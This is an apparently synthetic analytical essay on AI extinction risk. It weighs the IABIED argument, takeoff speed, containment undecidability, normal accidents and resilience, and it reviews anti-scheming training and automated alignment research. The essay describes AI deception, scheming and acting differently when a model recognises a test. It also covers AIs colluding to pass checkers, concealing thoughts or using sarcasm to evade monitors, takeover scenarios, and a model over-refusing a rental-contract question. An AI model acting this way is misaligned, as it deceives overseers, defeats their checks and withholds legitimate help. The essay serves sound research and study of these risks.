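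These comparisons show that some problems allow no second attempt, but not how likely failure is. NASA's first attempt to land on Mars, with Viking 1 in 1976, succeeded. Probe engineers, however, understand physics far better than anyone understands how a neural network forms goals, which is a reason to expect alignment to be harder. *IABIED Book Review* describes an opposing argument that neural networks are less fragile than rockets. Researchers can often swap neighbouring layers of a language model with little loss of performance, but a rocket would fail at once if a fuel tank and a fin were swapped.

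Computer security is the closest of these comparisons, because it involves an opponent who adapts to the defences. But the comparison assumes that the AI is hostile, which the argument about goals was supposed to establish.

### Whether gradual growth gives more attempts

Collier argues that if AI improves continuously, even fairly quickly, people will have more than one attempt. In her view, the case for certain doom relies on a "fast takeoff", a sharp jump from below human ability to far above it, which the book barely defends. She notes that AI progress, though fast, has followed fairly predictable trends. Models have spent years between the intelligence of a village idiot and that of Einstein, a range Yudkowsky once expected AI to cross in almost no time. Kraus likewise finds no clear reason in the book to expect a "clean break" between AIs weak enough to study and the first ones past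 the point of no return.

Harms replies with the example of an asteroid that astronomers spot too late for more than one attempt to deflect it. What people had learned from earlier spaceflight would be relevant, but they would still have only one attempt. He says Yudkowsky considers current alignment work insufficient, whereas Collier had claimed that Yudkowsky considers it irrelevant. He also points out that Sable, the AI in the book's takeover story, can't improve itself much until after it has defeated humanity, because the story is meant to show that the book's argument doesn't need an intelligence explosion.

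Harms is right that if anyone ever builds a system able to take permanent control, there has to be a first one, however slowly it arrives. But if progress is slow, the systems built just before it will resemble it more closely, so developers will learn more from testing them. A method that has worked on ten generations of models, each slightly more capable than the last, is more likely to work on the eleventh than one tested only on a much weaker chatbot. Collier is therefore right that the speed of progress affects the chance of success, even though it doesn't change the number of attempts.

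Even if capability grows smoothly, a system's behaviour and our ability to monitor it could still change abruptly. A misaligned system that has been waiting would have reason to change its behaviour as soon as it could win. Monitoring could also fail suddenly. One participant in the discussion of Harms's essay imagines an overseer who reads everything a model writes but has no sense of humour. The model could start using sarcasm without getting better at anything important, and the overseer may not notice that familiar words now mean something else.

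Another participant in the same discussion doubts that there will ever be a decisive system. He compares AI to successive generations of genetically enhanced people, each holding more of the wealth and the important jobs than the last. No single superhuman would seize the world, and people could correct mistakes along the way, as they did after Microsoft's chatbot Sydney became hostile to users. But people could also lose the ability to turn back before they noticed that anything was wrong. A ban on AI development, for instance, becomes more costly as more of the stock market depends on AI. If control shifted gradually in this way, there might be no single attempt to get right, and careful testing of each new model would be less useful than monitoring how much power people had handed over.

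Gradual growth helps only if people respond to the failures it reveals. Harms wrote in 2025 that developers were seeing a steady trickle of warning signs, none blatant enough to change their course. The Hugging Face attack and the incident behind OpenAI's September pause fit Collier's account better than the story of Sable. Kraus points out that in that story, the AI carries out cyberattacks and starts a plague without anyone suspecting it. But OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face attack didn't prevent the incident that led to the pause, so the two events are only modest evidence that developers will learn fast enough.

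### Whether anyone will find a lasting method in time

Yudkowsky thinks the deadline depends on other developers as well as the most careful one. In his 2022 list, he estimated that five other groups would become able to destroy the world within two years of the first. A safe but weak AI wouldn't stop them. He concluded that someone would have to use a powerful aligned AI for a "pivotal" act, one drastic enough to prevent anybody else from building a dangerous system. His example, which he doesn't recommend, was destroying all the world's GPUs, the chips used to train AI. A system that could do that would be extremely dangerous if its developers had made a mistake.

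This is a weak part of the argument, because governments might be able to stop other developers without using an AI. The book itself proposes a treaty to do so. Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that if powerful actors held back, this would only postpone the deadline unless progress in both chips and software stopped worldwide. But postponing it would give alignment researchers more time, which he says they lack.

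Kraus considers help from AI perhaps the best reason for optimism, because each generation of models could help to align the next. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that an AI able to solve alignment by itself would already be too intelligent and dangerous to trust, and that people can't tell which proposed solutions are right. They accept that AI could help with interpretability research, the study of what happens inside a model, but say that seeing a problem doesn't fix it. Even if many generations of models helped, one of them would be the first that could kill everyone.

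This reply rules out useful help only if models become dangerous before they become useful. Yudkowsky and Soares may be right about a model that solves alignment alone, but research also involves running experiments and looking for mistakes in other people's proposals, and a much weaker model could do some of that. Their point about checking is more serious, because people can't safely test a proposal on a superintelligence, and a plausible but wrong proposal could do more harm than none. Still, researchers can check some parts of a proposal without trusting the model that wrote it, and experiments on automated alignment research can measure how much of the work they can check this way.

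The word "insufficient" also implies a difficult forecast. To be sure that alignment work will fall short, someone has to know both how hard the problem is and how much researchers will have learned by the time they need the answer. Harms largely concedes this. He thinks it may be easy to predict that a misaligned superintelligence would defeat humanity, but hard to predict the state of alignment science when somebody builds one. So even a defender of the book at MIRI wants much more investment in alignment research, as well as a slowdown.

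### Whether a misaligned system would win

Yudkowsky imagines an AI that reaches the internet, emails DNA sequences to a company that makes proteins from them, and persuades somebody to mix the proteins. The mixture assembles microscopic machines that spread through the air and kill everyone at the same moment. He offers this as a lower bound on what such an AI could do, because he expects it to think of something better. In the book, he and Soares compare humanity fighting a superintelligence to a cavalry regiment of 1825 facing a modern army. A superintelligence could think thousands of times faster than people and copy itself in minutes. The online *Resources for Part II* explain that the story of Sable is one possible course of events, not a prediction.

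Kraus answers that intelligence is not the same as power, and that each stage of Sable's takeover is also a chance to stop it. Better security could keep the AI from stealing its own weights, the numbers that make up the model. Laboratories could make it harder to start a pandemic, and cheap AI monitors could read everything the system writes. Collier, replying to Harms, says the biologists she consulted were all extremely sceptical that anyone could develop such weapons without many slow experiments. Pinker made a similar argument. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a superintelligence would use simulations, extract far more from existing data and over-engineer its designs to allow for whatever it didn't know. Those methods would speed up development, but nobody knows whether they would speed it up enough.

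A clever system would presumably wait until it expected to win. But waiting is risky for the system, because its developers might replace it or retrain it with different goals, and human defences might improve. Less patient systems, or ones that misjudge their chances, might act too early and give people a warning.

People might also have other AIs on their side. Kraus suggests there could be billions of capable AI agents by the time a superintelligence appears, many of them with reason to oppose it. Yudkowsky expects sufficiently advanced systems to cooperate with each other and exclude humans. He argues that if one AI designs a machine and another checks it for safety, the designer could promise the checker a share of the future in return for approval. Kraus thinks even imperfect alignment might prevent most such deals. His argument is less reassuring if the agents are copies of one model,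 since they would share its faults.

Part of this dispute is about definitions. Harms says that the "it" in the book's title is a misaligned superintelligence capable of taking over the world. Such an AI could win by definition, so the open question is whether anyone will build one. Collier objects that no fixed level of intelligence is enough to conquer the world, because the outcome also depends on what people and other AIs do. If she is right, better security and pandemic defences raise the level of intelligence an AI must reach before a mistake becomes irreversible. These measures would give developers more chances to learn from failure, even if the measures did nothing to improve alignment.

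### What near-certainty requires

According to Kraus, Yudkowsky once told a journalist that he had a 99.5% chance of dying at the hands of AI. That is very hard to justify if the argument needs all four of its parts. If they are independent and each has a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 66%.

| Probability of each part | Probability of all four, if independent |
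|---|---|
| 80% | 41% |
| 90% | 66% |
| 95% | 81% |
| 99% | 96% |
| 99.87% | 99.5% |

The parts probably aren't independent. If capability jumps suddenly, for example, developers will learn less from earlier systems, have less time to find a method and face a stronger opponent. Suppose there is a 70% chance of a world in which each part is 99% likely, and a 30% chance of a gentler world in which each is 69% likely. Each part still has a 90% chance overall, but the chance of all four is about 74%, compared with 66% if they were independent. Multiplying still works when the parts are linked, provided that each probability assumes the earlier parts are true. Multiplying the overall probabilities instead will usually give an answer that is too low.

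Links between the parts can't produce near-certainty by themselves, though, because the chance that all four are true can't exceed the chance of the least likely one. If each part is 90% likely, the chance that all four are true is between 60% and 90%, however closely they are connected. Someone who is 99.5% sure of the conclusion has to be at least 99.5% sure of every part, including the forecast that alignment research won't succeed in time.

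The calculation above covers one attempt, but several developers might each build a dangerous system, which could raise the total risk. If each of ten attempts had an independent 20% chance of ending in disaster, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 89%. But the attempts wouldn't be independent either, since developers copy each other's methods, and an early success might help protect everyone from later mistakes.

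A 66% chance of human extinction would still be horrifying, but preparation could do much more to lower it than to lower a 99.5% chance. With four independent parts at 90% each, work that reduced any one of them to 80% would lower the total from about 66% to 58%. Harms agrees with Collier that the book doesn't establish that building a superintelligence would certainly kill everyone, though he thinks it shows the danger is extreme. Collier thinks that if superintelligence would inevitably bring doom, the only option would be to prevent anyone from building it, but if doom is merely possible, people have to compare options by how much each lowers the risk.

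### What would change the odds

Each part of the book's argument gives some reason to expect particular results from systems that can't yet take over, although Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu call the theory untestable and nobody can safely test its final step.

The claim about goals would be weaker if teams could reliably find an unwanted goal that another team had hidden in a model, without being told what to look for. It would also be weaker if models kept their intended goals in situations very different from their training. It would be stronger if misbehaviour kept returning in new settings after developers had trained it out, or if models with the same training record turned out to have different goals.

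Testing on weak systems would look more useful if predictions of the next model's misbehaviour kept proving correct, especially across a large jump in capability. It would look less useful if a safeguard worked for several generations and then failed without warning. Models that behaved worse when they believed nobody was testing them would be especially worrying, because developers would have less reason to trust any good test result.

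If an alignment method developed on one model with help from AI still worked on a much stronger model, that would count against the claim that nobody will find a lasting method in time. The evidence would be better if people could check why the method worked. If experts repeatedly approved AI-written proposals that contained serious mistakes, Yudkowsky and Soares would have a stronger case that people can't tell right solutions from wrong ones.

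As for whether a misaligned system would win, it would be reassuring if control methods withstood a strong model's best efforts to defeat them, or if biology continued to depend on slow laboratory work. It would be much more worrying if models began to design dangerous organisms that worked without repeated experiments, or if AIs assigned to monitor other AIs started hiding the other AIs' misbehavior.

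## Testing the claim that some dangers cannot be foreseen

Watching weaker systems for warning signs helps only if people can recognise the danger when they see it. Some writers think any such search will miss some of the risk from advanced AI. A group of computer scientists has argued this from the mathematics of computation, and the sociologist Charles Perrow argued something similar about complex technology in general. The alignment researcher Geoffrey Irving argues it from the state of alignment research. Even if these arguments are right, preparation is futile only if people can't prepare for dangers they can't foresee. Often they can, as when a hospital keeps spare beds that can be used whichever disease comes next.

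### What no procedure can decide

A yes-or-no question about programs is undecidable if no procedure can answer it correctly, in finite time, for every program. The classic example is the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will ever finish running on a given input. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no checker can always answer this correctly. If one could, a programmer could write a program that runs the checker on its own code, then loops forever if the answer is "it will finish" and stops if the answer is "it won't". The checker would be wrong about that program.

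In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to almost any question about what a program computes. If some programs have a property and others lack it, and the property depends only on what output a program gives for each input, then no procedure can tell for every program whether it has that property.

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, applied this to AI. They imagine a function, Harm(*R*, *D*), that reports whether program *R* will harm people when it runs on data *D*, and they prove that it can't exist:

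1. Take any program *T* and any input *I*.
2. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that runs *T* on *I* in isolation and, if that ever finishes, does something that harms people.
3. HaltHarm harms people if, and only if, *T* finishes on *I*.
4. Harm could therefore solve the halting problem, by checking HaltHarm. Since nothing can solve the halting problem, Harm can't exist.

To apply this to superintelligence, they assume that a superintelligent machine must be able to simulate any program, with the state of the world as its input. They conclude that nobody can compute a containment strategy that would block such a machine whenever it was going to do harm and let it act otherwise. They also use Rice's theorem to argue that people might be unable to tell whether a machine is superintelligent. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) disputes how far Rice's theorem supports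 conclusions like these.

### What the proof leaves open

The proof rules out a checker that works on every program. But engineers need to know about the particular program they are working on, as the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge pointed out in its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops, for example, is predictable. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement.

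CSER also objects to the assumption about superintelligence. CSER argues that a person with pencil and paper could in principle carry out any program, but people have reasons for what they choose to calculate, and developers could build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs. Building such an AI is harder now that companies sell agents built mainly to write and run code, but developers can still limit what code an agent runs and what that code can access.

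The proof doesn't rule out a checker that never approves a program that is harmful by the definition it uses. Such a checker could approve a program only after finding a proof that it is safe, and refuse it if no proof turned up within a time limit. Turing's result implies only that it would also refuse some harmless programs. Alfonseca and colleagues say that the best case is a small but positive error rate, but all of those errors could be false alarms. False alarms would make the checker less useful, and the easiest way never to approve anything harmful is to approve nothing. The researchers doubt that formal proofs could cover a machine with powerful sensors and open-ended tasks such as ending epidemics.

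Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, accept the impossibility result and ask what can still be built. An ordinary neural network does a fixed amount of arithmetic for each input, so it always halts, and a tester could in principle try every input. But an input of only 300 bits has more possible values than there are atoms in the observable universe. They instead suggest adding a second program, the judge, to examine each output. The system replaces any output the judge rejects with one known to be acceptable, so it can't produce an output the judge would reject, whatever the network has learned. An agent that runs a model in a loop might never stop, which would break the guarantee, but a limit on the number of steps restores it.

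This guarantee is only as reliable as the judge. A judge for a chess program can check that every move is legal, but nobody knows how to write one that recognises every plan that would lead to deaths six months later. The hard part of proving an AI safe is defining harm and predicting what an action will do in the world, and this would be just as hard if Turing's undecidability result were false. CSER similarly concedes that complex programs can be unpredictable in practice and that this is a great potential source of risk.

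### Yampolskiy's wider claim

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, argues that advanced AI is uncontrollable, partly because of undecidability and partly because there are limits on how well people can explain, predict and verify the behaviour of a system more intelligent than they are. In *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), he concludes that AI can at best be made safer, never completely safe, and that this isn't enough when humanity's survival is at stake. The philosopher Sawsan Haider, who defines complete control as full predictability and total adherence to safety requirements, reaches a similar conclusion.

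By that standard nobody has complete control of a bridge or a surgical team, yet people rely on both. Yampolskiy answers that small risks accumulate. If a system makes a billion independent decisions, each with a one-in-a-billion chance of a fatal error, the chance of at least one fatal error is about 63%. This is a good reason to distrust any safeguard whose failure rate stays constant. A constant risk of 1% a year also adds up to about 63% over a century. But if the risk starts at 1% a year and halves every year, the total never exceeds about 2%. So besides showing that perfect safety is impossible, Yampolskiy has to show that people can't keep lowering the failure rate, or that the first few years are already too dangerous, and undecidability doesn't establish either.

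Safety work could be worth funding even on Yampolskiy's numbers. Scientific American reports his view that it might raise the odds of success from 1% to 2%. That would be a very small relative reduction in risk, but the absolute reduction of one percentage point is ten times what the funder in the earlier example required, and would save 80 million lives in expectation.

### Accidents that follow from the design

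Perrow wrote *Normal Accidents* (1984) after the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve had stuck open, but a light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The operators misread the state of the reactor and cut back its emergency cooling. Each fault was fairly ordinary, but nobody had planned for them to happen together.

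Perrow sorted technologies by how complex and how tightly coupled they are. In a complex system, parts interact in ways that the designers didn't plan and the operators can't easily see. In a tightly coupled system, one event leads quickly to the next, leaving little chance to intervene. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple, while a university is complex but loosely coupled, so mistakes there rarely become disasters. Perrow thought that systems with both properties, such as nuclear plants, would sooner or later have serious accidents however careful the staff were. He called these accidents "normal" because they follow from the design, even if they are rare.

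Adding safety devices may not help, because each device is another part that can interact with the rest. At the Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit in 1966, a metal plate that engineers had added as a safety measure came loose, blocked the coolant and caused some of the fuel to melt. Backups also protect less when a single fault can disable all of them. If three safeguards each fail a tenth of the time, and fail independently, all three fail together once in a thousand times. If a single fault disables all three 1% of the time, they fail together at least ten times as often.

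AI agents have already had accidents of this kind. The Indian Express' *AI's real danger is not the future* describes one at a project in Bengaluru that makes digital records of ancient inscriptions. Claude Code, an AI programming agent, was clearing a software cache when an error in its command started deleting files. The agent took four minutes to identify the cause, and its own safety system twice blocked its attempt to stop the deletion. The project lost about 15% of its records. Agents that can communicate add more unplanned interactions, as the Hugging Face attack showed on a larger scale.

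The main reply to Perrow came from researchers at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin. In the 1980s they began to study organisations that had far fewer accidents than his theory seemed to predict, such as American aircraft carriers and air traffic control. In these "high-reliability organisations", staff trained constantly and reported their own mistakes, and in an emergency whoever knew most made the decision, regardless of rank. These researchers often retell the case of a seaman on the carrier *Carl Vinson* who reported that he had lost a tool on the deck. Officers diverted all airborne aircraft to land bases until somebody found it, and the next day they commended him at a ceremony.

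Scott Sagan, a political scientist, compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear weapons. He found a series of near misses, some involving the safety measures themselves, even though decades without an accidental nuclear explosion seemed to favour the Berkeley group. In 1968 a bomber carrying nuclear weapons crashed in Greenland, near the Thule early-warning radar. The bomber's crew were there to confirm whether the base had been attacked if contact with it was lost. If the crash had caused a nuclear explosion, commanders might have mistaken it for an attack. Sagan concluded that Perrow's theory fitted the record better.

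The two sides agree that good organisation prevents accidents but disagree about how many will remain. Aviation and nuclear power have become much safer, so "inevitable" accidents can at least become rare. But AI companies will find it hard to copy aircraft carriers. A carrier's crew repeats the same operations thousands of times with equipment that changes slowly, whereas an AI company replaces its most important component every few months. A crew can also suspend landings without worrying that a competitor will overtake it.

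Perrow himself saw value in preparation. He wanted designers to simplify systems and loosen the coupling between their parts, and he wanted society to give up technologies whose accidents it couldn't tolerate, including nuclear weapons and nuclear power. For AI agents, looser coupling could mean requiring a delay before any irreversible action or letting them change only a few files at a time. Either measure might have saved most of the records in Bengaluru without anyone having predicted the quoting error.

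### Disputes that evidence may settle too late

Irving worked on AI safety at OpenAI and DeepMind and later served as chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute. In his TIME essay *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (Irving, 2026), he puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%, and says that what people do in the next two to ten years will decide whether it does. He uses this estimate, which he doesn't claim is precise, to make the point that several of the most fundamental debates about AI are unresolved. He doesn't expect anyone to resolve them before it is too late to change course.

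He gave his reasons in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. Like Yudkowsky, he thinks tests on weaker systems may reveal little about much stronger ones. He expects a "phase shift" once systems pass human level and people can no longer follow what the systems are doing. His experience makes him doubt that good behaviour will carry over to new situations. At DeepMind around 2022, his team trained a model called Sparrow to answer factual questions without saying anything racist. When they then trained it on poetry, its factual answers remained acceptable, but it readily wrote racist poems.

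The interviewer suggested that more capable models would generalise better. Irving thinks this is probably true, but he thinks people rely on it too much. He had recently asked one of Anthropic's latest models about his rental contract, and it refused to help, apparently because it mistook the question for a cyberattack.

Developers hope that AI systems will help to supervise stronger ones. One method is debate, in which two systems argue about an answer and a person judges. A liar is supposed to lose because the opponent can point out the lie. Beth Barnes, then at OpenAI, tested this with people arguing about physics problems before a judge who didn't know the answers. She found and fixed several flaws but got stuck on one, which was that a dishonest debater could win with an argument so long and complicated that neither side could find the mistake in it. The honest debater could say only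 that there was probably a flaw somewhere, but not where. Irving says there is still no good solution. Today's models aren't much help in studying the problem because they lose track of a debate after a couple of exchanges, which a superintelligence presumably wouldn't.

Barnes's experiment also counts against the strongest reading of Irving's title, because it revealed a serious problem in a method for supervising superhuman systems before any such system existed. Irving's new research organisation, Resolution, is trying to find more such problems early, using mathematical models of how a superintelligence might behave and small experiments that reproduce a future obstacle. TIME reported in a 2024 profile that he considered alignment solvable but feared that progress was too slow. He claims that some uncertainty will remain when decisions have to be made, which is much weaker than claiming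 that the danger is unknowable.

Yudkowsky, by contrast, expects almost certain failure. If we can't predict from present evidence how superintelligent systems will behave, we can't conclude that they will all turn out badly, so Irving's 50% is easier to defend. But 50% isn't a neutral default for someone who doesn't know. Suppose there are five independent debates, and each side of each debate has an even chance of being right. The probability of extinction is about 3% if it requires the pessimists to be right about all five, and about 97% if it requires them to be right about at least one. An estimate of 50% therefore needs an argument about how the debates combine.

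The clearest implication of Irving's essay is that waiting for better evidence is worthwhile only if the evidence will arrive while people can still act on it. A funder who expects it to arrive too late should act on the best estimate available now, as Irving does when he calls for a slowdown. This reasoning would no longer be persuasive if the main disagreements narrowed with each generation of models.

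### Preparing without a forecast

The podcast Clearer Thinking points out that *The Economist*'s preview of 2020, published late in 2019, didn't mention a pandemic, though COVID-19 was only months away. But planners had foreseen this kind of event, if not the virus or the date. Earlier in 2019, American health officials had run an exercise called Crimson Contagion, about an influenza pandemic that began in China.

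In a scenario exercise, participants play the roles they would have in a real emergency. The organisers give them news in stages, often incomplete or wrong, and they have to decide what to do before they learn more. Afterwards they list what went wrong, such as two agencies each believing the other was in charge. The scenario will almost certainly not come true in detail, so it is better to run several very different scenarios and look for the weaknesses that keep appearing. An exercise about an AI system that has copied itself to rented computers and one about a criminal gang using a stolen model might both reveal that no official has the authority to order a data centre to shut down.

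An exercise achieves little if nobody acts on its findings. The Crimson Contagion exercise exposed confusion over responsibilities and a lack of medical supplies, and both problems recurred in 2020. Counting plans can also overstate preparedness. In October 2019 the Global Health Security Index ranked the United States as the best prepared of 195 countries, but the country later had one of the world's highest death tolls from COVID-19. A better test of preparedness is whether the same failure recurs in the next exercise.

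Spare capacity works against dangers that nobody has identified. Before 2020, researchers had spent years studying related coronaviruses and a way of making vaccines quickly from a virus's genetic code. Moderna settled on a vaccine design within days of the new virus's genome being published. In *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination* (2022), Oliver Watson and colleagues estimated that vaccines prevented about 14 to 20 million deaths in their first year of use. The estimate comes from a model, but unlike the expert opinions about AI mitigation, it rests on data from a real catastrophe.

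The same capacity would be useful against a pathogen designed with AI. CNA's *How would AI kill all humans?* describes Stanford researchers who used an AI model to create 16 new viruses and had a mail-order laboratory make them, for a couple of hundred thousand dollars at most. Those viruses infect bacteria, but some of the steps have clearly become cheap. Laboratories can screen orders against a list of dangerous sequences, though a list may miss something new. A good respirator or better ventilation reduces the spread of any airborne germ, including one nobody has seen before. These measures also save lives in natural pandemics, so a funder can justify them without settling how dangerous AI is.

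In computer security, the equivalents include separating networks so that one break-in doesn't expose everything, and keeping copies of data where an attacker can't reach them. After losing its records, the organisation behind the Bengaluru project began spending 1.5 million rupees on better backups. Backups need testing, because many organisations discover only during an emergency that theirs don't work. Anyone who relies on an AI system also needs a way to carry on without it. If a hospital can't function without its AI system, its managers will hesitate to turn the system off when it starts to misbehave.

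### Where resilience runs out

When a disaster comes first and people then fail to recover from it, the chance of an existential catastrophe by that route is

P(existential catastrophe) = P(disaster) × P(no recovery, given disaster).

Suppose there is a 10% chance of an enormous AI-assisted pandemic and, if it happened, a 5% chance that civilisation would never recover. The existential risk from such a pandemic is then 0.5%. Better food reserves and medical capacity might halve the chance of failing to recover, which would cut the existential risk by 0.25 percentage points without making the pandemic any less likely. In practice the two probabilities are linked. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) note in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that the same institutions and infrastructure may support both prevention and recovery. They add that people live in many different places and conditions, so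 anyone predicting extinction has to explain why adaptation would fail everywhere.

Resilience helps most with accidents, terrorism and infrastructure failures, because the harm eventually ends on its own or people can contain it. A terrorist's virus might mutate, but a hostile superintelligence could redesign its virus each time doctors found a treatment. It could also attack the backups, vaccine factories and communications that people would use to organise a response. In 80,000 Hours' *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano expects AI systems to have advantages over people in hacking, persuasion, robotics and weapons development, and he thinks shutting them down would be harder than it sounds.

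Irving's essay names four skills that he thinks would be enough for an AI to kill everyone. *TIME Essay Warns of 50% Chance Superintelligent AI Kills Humanity* (2026) summarises them as hacking, persuading people to act for it, concealing its thoughts, and coordinating with other agents. General preparation helps somewhat against hacking, and rules that require two people to approve a dangerous action make persuasion harder. But preparation does very little about concealment, because a plan that nobody has noticed doesn't trigger an emergency response.

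A contributor to Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (2026) calls for an international ban on developing more powerful AI, concluding that "all other efforts at resilience are meaningless if humanity goes extinct". This is right about an AI takeover that has already succeeded, since recovery is then impossible by definition. Before that point, secure computers and a population that is hard to infect would make a takeover more difficult, and might defeat a system only somewhat more capable than people. Nobody knows how much more capable a system would have to be before these defences stopped mattering. Resilience is therefore a much better investment for someone who mainly fears pandemics and cyberattacks than for someone whose main worry is superintelligence, for whom it is a poor substitute for alignment or restraint.

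Stockpiles wouldn't help if people gradually handed their work and decisions to AI systems, a route that Sienicki and Sienicki treat separately because it needn't begin with a disaster. It might help to keep enough people who can still do the work, and to check from time to time that they can. A power company could run its grid for a day each year with its AI systems switched off, and treat it as a warning if the test ever seemed too risky to run.

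## Measuring what technical safety work achieves

Anyone who fears superintelligence more than pandemics needs to know whether alignment research works, because stockpiles and backups can't replace it. Researchers can count how often today's models misbehave, apply a safety method and count again. The two counts give a *p* and a *q* for one kind of misbehaviour. This is better evidence than expert opinion, but it doesn't directly measure the risk of catastrophe.

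### What a fair test needs

A tester has to start with a failure that different people would count the same way. "Deception" is too vague, but a tester can count how often a model claims to have fixed a program when it hasn't. The tester then runs the same model on the same tasks with and without the safety method. Comparing a new model with last year's isn't enough, because the new one also differs in size and training data.

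Some of the tasks should be unlike anything in the training, because the model may have learned to behave well only in familiar situations, as the CoinRun player learned to run to the end of the level instead of getting the coin. The tester should also repeat the comparison on a stronger model, since a method that fails on a model twice the size is unlikely to work on a superintelligence. No such test can include a system able to take over, so it remains doubtful whether results from weaker systems would apply to one.

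A model that refuses every request will never help a terrorist, so testers also have to check that the model is still useful. The test must also be large enough to catch rare failures. If a model does something dangerous once in every 1,000 tasks, it has a 74% chance of getting through 300 test tasks without doing it. At that rate, a company running a million tasks a day would face about 1,000 failures a day.

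### Training models not to scheme

Scheming means pretending to be aligned while secretly pursuing another goal. *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes how OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, tried to train two models not to scheme. OpenAI did most of the training and Apollo led the testing. They counted "covert actions", in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to its task.

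Punishing a model for scheming might teach it only to avoid getting caught, so the researchers instead trained o3 and o4-mini, two of OpenAI's reasoning models at the time, to read a short list of principles and reason about them before acting. The principles forbid covert actions and strategic deception. They also require the model to report violations, and to refuse a task and alert somebody if it can't comply with the principles. The researchers hoped that a model reasoning from general principles would behave well in situations the training hadn't covered.

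They tested this with 26 evaluations covering more than 180 simulated environments. Different researchers had built these environments, using different methods from those used for the training tasks. OpenAI also ran a test on conversations resembling ordinary ChatGPT use, where deception usually means something like the model claiming to have finished a job it hasn't done.

| Test | Before training | After training | Relative reduction |
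|---|---|---|---|
| Covert actions by o3 in new environments | 13% | 0.4% | 97% |
| Covert actions by o4-mini in new environments | 8.7% | 0.3% | 97% |
| Deception in realistic conversations | 31.4% | 14.2% | 55% |

The first two results are impressive, though some rare, serious failures remained. The third is much weaker. OpenAI warns that it measured this one differently, so the figures aren't directly comparable, and says it doesn't fully understand why the improvement was smaller.

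One possible reason is that the models recognised many of the tests. To check whether this mattered, the researchers edited the models' written reasoning. Covert actions became more common when they removed remarks about being tested and rarer when they inserted them. The anti-scheming training had also made the models more likely to recognise tests, so some of the improvement may have come from that alone.

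An invented example shows how misleading this could be. Suppose a model acts covertly 20% of the time when it thinks a situation is real, and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 35% of tests, testers will measure a rate of 13%. If training only raises recognition to 98%, the measured rate falls to 0.4%. Those two measured rates match the published figures for o3, but the model in this example would be just as dangerous in real use as before. Training probably did improve o3's real behaviour, since deception also fell by about half in the realistic conversations, but the 97% figure doesn't show by how much.

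OpenAI found that ordinary training for capability also makes models better at noticing when they are being tested, so this problem is likely to grow even if nobody trains models against scheming. The experiment also didn't try the method on a stronger model, and the funder from the earlier example would learn more from that test than from a more precise figure for o3. Suppose scheming accounts for a third of the risk of extinction. If training removed 55% of that third, the total risk would fall by about 18%. If only a fifth of that benefit survived in much stronger systems, the risk would fall by about 4%, less than the tenth the funder was counting on. Using the 97% figure instead of 55% would raise that only to about 6%.

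### Letting AI do the alignment research

Kraus hoped that each generation of models would help align the next. In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested a limited version of this idea through Anthropic's fellowship programme, and reported the results in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They chose ten failures that researchers already know how to measure, including flattery, deception, power seeking and compliance with disguised harmful requests. They assigned five AI agents to each failure, all running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8.

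An agent read the research literature, proposed a training method and used it on a small open model for about half an hour on a single chip. A separate program scored the result. The agents shared their findings and kept trying for up to 48 hours. Chen and colleagues scored each method on three to five benchmarks (standard tests) by the share of the possible improvement it achieved:

share of gap closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

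For example, a method that raises a model's honesty score from 40% to 70% closes half of the gap to 100%. They combined the results across benchmarks with a geometric mean, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve. A method that closed 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would score zero, whereas an ordinary average would give it 60%.

The agents never saw the test questions, and Chen and colleagues also hid one entire additional benchmark for each failure. Another AI system inspected the agents' code and rejected methods that used test data or copied the behaviour of a stronger model.

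For all ten failures, the model trained with the top-ranked method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The gains persisted when Chen and colleagues applied the chosen methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. They also tested the models with Petri, an auditing tool in which one AI invents situations to provoke another into misbehaving over several turns of conversation. The trained models did better on almost every failure. Most of the models had only 2 to 7 billion parameters (adjustable internal numbers), but agents also reduced all ten failures at once in larger models, including one with 72 billion.

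The methods may have made the models less useful. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly made a model worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions, but their check could reliably detect only falls of at least about 11 to 13 percentage points. Scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The check therefore rules out a collapse in usefulness, but a company might hesitate to accept even the smaller losses seen here in a product.

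#### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues also gave 28 people who had published on these failures up to eight hours to propose methods, and received 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, taking 6.4 hours on average to do so. On deception, according to Anthropic, the agents closed 85% of the gap, while the human ideas closed 20%. An agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher.

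The agents mostly tested their ideas and revised them, which the people couldn't do, so the comparison wasn't direct. The agents' result was also partly luck, because it was the best of roughly 150 scored methods. If 150 equally good methods each had a typical random error of 3 points, the top score would be about 8 points too high on average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems, and add that researchers at the leading companies might have done better with more time and resources.

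In a fairer comparison, they started 30 runs from a human idea and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others. The two groups performed about equally well, so expert guidance seems to add little once a good benchmark exists. But people chose the failures and designed the benchmarks, without which the agents would have had nothing to improve.

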